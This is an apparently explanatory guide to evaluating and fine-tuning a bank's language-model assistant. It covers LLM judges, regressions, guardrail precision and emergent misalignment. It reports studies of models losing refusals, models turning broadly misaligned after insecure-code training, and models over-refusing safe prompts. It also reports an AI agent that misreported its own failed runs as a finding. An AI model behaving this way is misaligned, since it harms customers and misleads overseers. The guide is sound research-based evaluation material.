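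Another subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 examples. Frontier models scored below 32% on it in 2025, but that figure is too old to describe current models. A high score wouldn't prove that patients benefit, because a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

HealthBench also measures reliability with worst-of-k, in which the model answers the same question k times and only the lowest score counts. Suppose four answers to the same customer score 20%, 75%, 80% and 85%. Their average is 65%, but worst-of-4 is 20%. Worst-of-2 is the average of the lower score across the six possible pairs. The lower score is 20% in three pairs, 75% in two and 80% in one, so worst-of-2 is (60 + 150 + 80) / 6, or about 48%. The score never rises as k grows. When every answer either passes or fails, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts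 succeed.

Worst-of-k suits advice that goes straight to customers, because thousands of people may ask the same question and each sees only one answer. For drafts that a financial adviser rewrites anyway, the average is probably a better guide to how much work the model saves.

### Using a language model as the judge

Human graders are expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. HealthBench's grading prompt, which *MEDIC* (2024) reprints, contains the conversation and a single rubric item. The judge must return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for that item, so a rubric with ten items takes ten verdicts. An answer must meet every requirement in the item, but it needn't include every example listed after "such as".

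For pairwise preference, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks one answer or declares a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several ways of prompting five models from 2024 and 2025. The most successful method asked the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflicted, the result was a tie.

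With this method, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 71.0% of 400 comparisons. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Soumik reports a kappa of 0.549, which implies that chance would have produced about 36% agreement, since (0.71 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.55. Whether 71% is good enough also depends on how often people agree with each other. If two of the bank's reviewers agree on only 75% of comparisons, a judge that agrees with them on 71% does nearly as well as a third reviewer would.

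For judges that pass or fail one answer at a time, overall agreement can be misleading. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with 1,000 answers, of which 83 break a safety policy:

| | Violations found | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 75% |

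Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's recall on violations and the share of acceptable answers it doesn't flag. Youden's J is the sum of the same two rates minus 1, which is about 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. On average, the measured gap between two models' violation rates is the true gap multiplied by J. If one model breaks the policy 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A will on average show a gap of 6.1 points and Judge B a gap of 4.9.

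Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the judge with the higher balanced accuracy. This is a good default, but false flags also add random noise, which J doesn't measure. If the two models' true violation rates were 1% and 3%, Judge B would separate them slightly more reliably than Judge A on the same number of answers, despite its lower J. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any a bank would consider.

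### What sways a judge

A judge's errors are systematic. In Soumik's experiment the largest bias was towards formatting. The judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge picks markdown every time. Four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, the same four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average, so markdown being easier to read may not fully explain the judges' preference.

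Length had a more mixed effect. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. A bank therefore shouldn't simply penalise length, because that may lower the score of an answer that is longer because it includes necessary information, such as the deadline.

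The order of the answers hardly mattered to these judges, although earlier studies had found a strong effect. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that also handle images, found that some were still sensitive to order and even more sensitive to padding. Repeating the comparison with the order swapped takes only a second call, so it remains a sensible precaution.

Judges also tend to favour their own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this particularly concerning because it directly undermines comparisons between models. If the bank is choosing between Claude and Gemini, neither should be the only judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Such a judge would favour an assistant that firmly states the old 120-day deadline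 over one that tells the customer to check the deadline, so the judge's prompt needs to include the current guide.

Better prompts reduced these problems without removing them. Soumik's combined method raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

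### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true share of good answers from the share the judge passes. This needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The answers that pass are a mixture of good ones that the judge recognised and bad ones that it missed:

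observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 80% of the assistant's answers. The true share of good answers is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. To check this, take 1,000 answers, 857 good and 143 bad. The judge passes about 771 of the good ones and 29 of the bad ones, 800 in total.

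The raw score was too low in this case, but the same judge overrates poor assistants. If only 40% of answers were good, it would pass 48% of all answers (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). Its raw score is right on average only when two thirds of the answers are good. The judge also shrinks differences between assistants, so raw scores of 80% and 73% correspond to true rates of about 86% and 76%. The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, and the correction is useless when J is near zero because small errors in the inputs then cause huge errors in the result.

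People have to label some answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and these estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the usual sampling error. Suppose the bank estimates the judge's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad answers, then has the judge grade 1,000 others. Under the paper's variance formula, the corrected 86% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. The raw 80% would appear to have a margin of only 2.5 points, and that interval would not include the true rate.

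Those 200 labels might have given a more precise estimate without the judge. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers and 86% were good, the margin of error would be about 5 points. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini did. Their correction reduced bias for all six models they tested on Chatbot Arena, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

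A judge is useful mainly because the bank can run it on every new version of the assistant without collecting labels again. With Lee and colleagues' correction, the bank can do this even if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with a known answer key. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's,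 so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fiedler's safer alternative, PPI++, needs labels for each model. It starts from the pass rate that people gave a labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, this method correctly showed that Gemma was better but overestimated its lead as about 15 points instead of 4.8. In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate, it correctly showed no clear difference, while the raw verdicts and the shared correction both wrongly showed Gemma behind.

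Fine-tuning makes this problem likely because it often changes the length and format of answers, both of which sway judges. A bank that compares its assistant before and after fine-tuning should therefore label a sample of answers from each version and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for both. If the two values of J are far apart, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most welcome result.

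### Whole pieces of work

Research reports and designs are harder to judge because many small decisions have to fit together. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would have been poor judges of these tasks.

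A team that chose between the two models by the index would have missed that gap. But the gap comes from one organisation's work and probably from few tasks, since Epoch's previous round, in October 2026, had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The gap is a reason for a bank to test models on its own work, where Fable 5.2 may not lead by 17 points.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met an average of 65% of rubric items in the October round, but a task that meets 65% of its items is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' outputs that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment like that can earn points for its plan, code and charts, but its conclusion is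 worthless. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if an employee had made it.

The average also understates how much of the original work models can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps a test difficult, but it leaves those successes out of the average.

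*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. Work that falls short gets no partial credit. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

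As with extracted records, the strict measure matters most when nobody will repair the output. At a 41% acceptance rate, most clients would get a report they had grounds to reject. If an analyst edits every report first, the share of rubric items met is more informative, especially if the bank also records how long the editing takes. An acceptance rate counts a report with one wrong figure and a report with a useless plan equally as failures, though the first may take five minutes to fix and the second a day.

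## What fine-tuning changes besides the target task

Fine-tuning a model for one task changes weights it also uses for other tasks, so it can get worse at them. A regression is a drop in performance on something the team didn't mean to change, such as answering in the customer's language or refusing to help with fraud.

A higher score on held-out examples, which the team keeps out of training to test the model, can't reveal a regression outside the target task. These examples come from the same collection as the training data, so they lack whatever it lacks. If the bank trains its assistant on disputes written in English and tests it on 500 other English disputes, the assistant could lose its ability to use Malay and start explaining how to commit card fraud without its score dropping.

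In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The average error on new meal descriptions fell from 35.3 to 16.4. But the models also gave carbohydrate estimates for greetings such as "Hello, world!", and the share of non-food messages they recognised as non-food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%.

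### Comparing three models

To find regressions, the bank needs to run the same tests on three models: the base model (here, the model as it was before the bank's own fine-tuning), the base model with a well-written prompt, and the fine-tuned model. Here are some invented results:

| Test | Base model | Base model, good prompt | Fine-tuned model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support cases handled correctly | 70% | 78% | 84% |
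| General questions answered correctly | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The fine-tuned model scores 14 points higher than the plain base model on support cases. The prompt accounts for 8 of those points, and the bank can use it without training anything. Fine-tuning accounts for the other 6, but it also lowers the score on general questions by 2 points and refusals of harmful requests by 12.

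The bottom row would reveal a model that refuses everything. The general questions should cover what customers ask outside the target task, including in other languages. All three models should answer the same questions, so that a paired significance test can check whether a 2-point loss is more than chance.

Measuring what fine-tuning changed requires testing the base model as well as the fine-tuned one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that existing safety benchmarks measure a model's safety at one point in time, which mixes faults it already had with faults that fine-tuning introduced. If a fine-tuned model refuses only 84% of harmful requests and its base model refused the same share, changing the fine-tuning data probably wouldn't help.

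### Lost refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change. Fraud was among the categories where safety fell most consistently, so a bank should check the fraud score separately.

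Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer open models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the rate of compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

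The kind of training data made a large difference. These are the results for seven of the models, each trained with LoRA three times on each dataset:

| Training data | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
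| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

A model that only sorts disputes is closer to the bottom rows, and a general support assistant is closer to the top ones. But the bank still needs the refusal test, even for a narrow task. All three GSM8K exceptions were versions of OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, although the same model barely changed in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

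Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that depend on a starting number called a seed. Cao and colleagues found that versions of the same model trained on the same data with different seeds typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Dolly with five seeds, and the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The bank therefore has to test the exact version it plans to release, and test again if it retrains, even on the same data.

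These models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even when they no longer refuse them. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart from each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated them almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Testing whether a model internally distinguishes harmful requests is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many it refuses.

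Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A bank's dispute classifier might similarly reply "disputed payment" to a request for help with money laundering, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. Judges should have a separate label for incoherent answers, and a person should read a sample of them.

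In the same study, harmfulness mostly rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, it ended close to where it started. Testing an early version could therefore overstate how harmful the final one is.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on 250 safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. An evaluation that used only harmful requests would have missed the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

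### Lost abilities

The loss of general abilities can range from trivial to severe. Tang and colleagues compared 19 pairs of base and fine-tuned models and found that general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. That average weights 11 scores equally, and two of them, both for the nutrition models, fell by more than 75 points. The other nine fell by about 24 points on average, still a large drop. Many of the scores depend on following instructions about format or language, so some of the loss is in how the models answer rather than what they know.

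*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much smaller losses after training Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a specialised programming language. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 1.5 on maths (three problems out of 200) and 0.6 on coding (one out of 164). The paper concludes that its LoRA-based method effectively prevents forgetting, but these three benchmarks would miss many of the regressions a bank's customers would notice.

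*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data slightly raised its scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on a test of following instructions, but lowered its scores on tasks in several languages by 16.4%. A bank that looked only at the first two scores would have released a model that served some of its customers much worse.

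In the study of seven models, larger models weren't consistently safer from such losses, and the pattern differed between model families. Gemma models became much more likely to refuse when a request left something out, while Qwen models lost more in other languages.

Some changes aren't clearly regressions. After training on example answers, Gemma's responses became 39% less wordy. A bank may welcome shorter replies if they still include the deadline and the address for the written confirmation. It makes sense to decide before testing which changes count as losses and how large a loss is acceptable, because a team that has just gained 6 points will be tempted to explain the losses away.

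### What reduces the losses

Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data only partly preserves safety. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst rating was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still far above the original model's 5.5%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, so doubling the number of examples brought no further improvement.

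Training on answers in the model's own style seems more promising. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness rose far less than when it was trained on the original answers. A model can't learn a new task by copying what it already does, but a bank could have the model generate several answers to each question and train it only on those the bank's reviewers approve.

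The training method also affects how much general scores fall. Thede and colleagues compared ordinary training on example answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With comparable training, general scores fell by 12.7% on average after ordinary training and by less than 3% after DPO. Adding DPO after ordinary training recovered some of the losses.

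Changing the weights less also reduces forgetting, but the model usually learns the target task less well. In Thede and colleagues' tests, LoRA adapters with fewer trainable weights forgot less and learned less, and averaging the old and new weights involved the same trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports avoiding this trade-off by taking smaller training steps while the model's errors are large, typically early in training. This reduced forgetting without lowering task accuracy, whereas using smaller steps throughout training did lower it.

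Another option is to have the base model write the final answer. Tang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer first, then added that answer to the base model's prompt. This kept 92% of the gain on the target tasks and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. The method requires two model calls per message. The benchmarks didn't include harmful requests, so a bank would still have to test refusals.

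### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model behave harmfully in areas that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

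The follow-up by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. On a set of harmless questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers chose the questions, so these figures don't predict how often a bank's customers would get such answers.

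Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. If so, a bank that trains its assistant on examples of scam messages should include the context, such as a customer asking what a scam looks like.

These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would miss the problem. The bank also needs to ask harmless, open-ended questions and have a judge look for harmful answers.

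Betley and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. Most of this work uses synthetic data. One study that used incorrect answers written by people also found broad misalignment, but the model gave incoherent answers too, so it is less clear how a few bad replies in a bank's old chat logs would affect a model trained on them.

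Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* argues that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that learning to misbehave generally is a more stable and efficient solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, though differences in answer length explained most of the apparent improvement. The effect seems real, but its size in any one experiment may depend heavily on details such as answer length.

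Remedies for misalignment can also hide it from the usual tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found little misalignment in most cases after retraining on good data. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that passed standard evaluations after similar retraining, then misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original training data. The bank should therefore ask some of its unrelated questions in the format it used for fine-tuning, such as its template for dispute forms.

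Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so the model needs testing even when its training data has been checked. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for examples that would push the model's weights in a harmful direction, even if their text looks harmless. These may include records of failed tool calls, which a bank's logs probably contain.

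### Deciding whether to release the model

Whether the bank should release the fine-tuned model in the first table depends on whether it has a guardrail. Take the input guardrail from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If it is equally likely to make a mistake whatever the model would have answered, the options look like this:

| System | Support cases handled correctly | Harmful requests not refused or blocked |
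|---|---|---|
| Base model with good prompt, no guardrail | 78% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model, no guardrail | 84% | 16% |
| Base model with good prompt, guardrail | 74% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, guardrail | 80% | 1.6% |

Without a guardrail, fine-tuning quadruples the share of harmful requests that the model answers. If those answers could help someone empty a customer's account, a 6-point gain on support cases doesn't justify the increase, and the bank should retrain the model or keep the old one.

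Releasing the fine-tuned model is much easier to defend if the bank already has the guardrail. With the guardrail in place, fine-tuning still raises the task score by nearly 6 points, and the share of harmful requests that get through rises only from 0.4% to 1.6%.

A bank that would add the guardrail only to make the fine-tuned model acceptable should compare the first and last rows. The gain shrinks to about 2 points because the guardrail blocks some customers whose cases the model would have handled correctly. The score on general questions falls from 81% to 75%. Based on these figures, a bank that cares mainly about service would do better to keep the base model and its good prompt.

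The 1.6% figure could also be badly wrong, because it assumes that the guardrail and the model fail independently. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the guardrail misses 100 and the fine-tuned model fails to refuse 160. If the same subtle wording gets past both, all 100 requests that the guardrail misses could get through, which is 10% of the total. The bank should first run the guardrail on the requests that the base model refused and the fine-tuned model now answers, and then test the guardrail and model together.

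An input guardrail offers little protection against emergent misalignment, because the model gives the harmful answer to a harmless customer question. The bank needs an output guardrail whose policy covers dangerous advice as well as leaked data and false promises of refunds.

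## Precision, recall and the rarity of harmful requests

The input guardrail in the earlier examples flags 90% of forbidden messages and 5% of allowed ones. When the bank's reviewers tested it, one in ten messages was forbidden, and two thirds of the flags were correct. If only one customer message in a thousand breaks the policy, its precision falls to 1.8%, and a reviewer has to read more than 50 flagged messages, on average, to find one real violation.

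The base rate is the share of traffic that breaks the policy. Precision and F1 depend on it, while recall and the false-positive rate don't.

### How the base rate enters precision

Recall is the share of harmful requests (here, those the policy forbids) that the guardrail flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that it flags. If only the number of allowed requests doubles, false positives roughly double and both rates stay the same. Precision falls because it is the share of all flagged requests that are harmful, and more of the flagged requests are now allowed ones.

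Let b be the base rate, r recall and f the false-positive rate. Harmful requests make up a share b of all traffic, and the guardrail flags a share r of them, so correct flags are br of all traffic. Allowed requests make up the other 1 − b, and the guardrail flags a share f of those, which adds (1 − b)f of false flags. Dividing correct flags by all flags gives

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

A better guardrail might have a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a balanced test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 allowed requests, it correctly flags 4,750 harmful requests and wrongly flags 50 allowed ones, so its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.97. If the bank then runs it on a million real requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 allowed ones. Its precision falls to 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%, and its F1 falls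 to 0.16.

| Base rate | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Once the base rate is below 10%, lowering it further hardly changes the number of false flags, but precision falls sharply because there are fewer harmful requests to catch.

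Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) point out in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that the base rate of a test set is often arbitrary. In a medical dataset, for example, it depends on how many healthy people the researchers included for comparison.

Precision also depends on how harm is defined. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts. They labelled most of the texts by toxicity score, counting a text as unsafe if its score was above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of texts counted as unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%. Qwen3Guard flagged the same texts in both cases, but its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%. Its recall rose from 71% to 92%, probably because the texts that still counted as unsafe were more blatant. Recall therefore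 depends on what the harmful requests are like, though not on how many arrive.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the guardrail can make at most 950 false flags, the same as its number of correct ones. That is about 0.095% of the 999,000 allowed requests, less than a tenth of its current rate. Better recall can't make up the difference, because catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

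The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × b / (1 − b)

The ratio r / f, called the likelihood ratio, is 95 for this guardrail, so a flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies the same formula to tools that help US courts predict violent reoffending, and calculates the ratio a tool needs for half of its flags to be correct. The required ratio is 19 at a base rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. At the 0.1% base rate in our example, it would be 999, and a precision of 90% would require a ratio nine times as high.

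Pollanen proves that recalibration, which rescales a guardrail's scores to match observed frequencies, doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The requests stay in the same order, so any threshold on the new scale flags the same requests as some threshold on the old one. Raising the threshold can improve the ratio, but it also lowers recall, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

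A second check on the 10,940 flagged requests may help more. Of these requests, 8.7% are harmful, so the second check starts from a much higher base rate. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it flags about 902 harmful requests and 100 allowed ones, for a precision of 90%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second check is more likely to wrongly flag an allowed request if the first one did.

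Many detectors have likelihood ratios far below 95. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are made up, GPT-5.1's precision is only 4.0%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the made-up references, but their precision was below 3%, so they must have wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine ones. A benchmark can still show which detector will have the best precision, because the detector with the highest likelihood ratio has the highest precision at every base rate.

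### From break-ins to conversations about suicide

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before LLM guardrails existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare break-ins are.

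If the system detected every break-in and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it detected only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of an intrusion detection system more than missed break-ins do, and expected staff to start ignoring the alarms. The evidence for this reaction came from the control of plants such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also assumed a value for the base rate.

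OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses real traffic to estimate how often ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column below shows the precision that the guardrail with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have if it checked each message.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision of the example guardrail |
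|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.8% |

(For suicide, the figure for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users doesn't.)

OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would roughly double the estimate for psychosis and mania messages.

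The base rate also depends on whether you count messages or users. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message. A bank whose guardrail checks each message separately needs the base rate for messages, but a customer who sends many messages is more likely to be wrongly blocked at least once.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 can be written directly in terms of the counts:

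F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 doesn't include true negatives, the allowed requests that get through. In the example with a million requests, F1 is 1,900 / (1,900 + 9,990 + 50) = 0.16. It would still be 0.16 if the bank had never received the 989,010 allowed requests that passed, even though the guardrail would then have blocked every allowed request.

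A guardrail that flags everything had an F1 of 0.18 when one message in ten was forbidden. On a balanced test set, half of its flags are correct, so its F1 rises to 0.67, which looks respectable even though the guardrail would make the bank's assistant unusable. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, also note that F1 changes if the positive and negative classes are swapped. If evaluators treat allowed requests as the positive class, the same guardrail has an F1 of zero.

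Two recent guardrail benchmarks have nearly equal shares of safe and unsafe texts, and flagging everything would beat some of the tested models on both. In *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 57% of prompts are unsafe. *TRACE* compares 18 guardrail models mainly by F1, which it calls "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". Flagging every prompt would score an F1 of 0.73 and beat six of the 18 models. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of texts are unsafe at the standard cut-off, so flagging every text would score 0.71 and beat eight of the 14 models.

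Models that score below this baseline may still be useful. ShieldGemma has an F1 of only 0.59 in the second benchmark, but it flags 45% of the unsafe texts and, judging from its precision, about 12% of the safe ones. Its flags therefore help distinguish unsafe texts from safe ones, which a guardrail that flags everything can't do.

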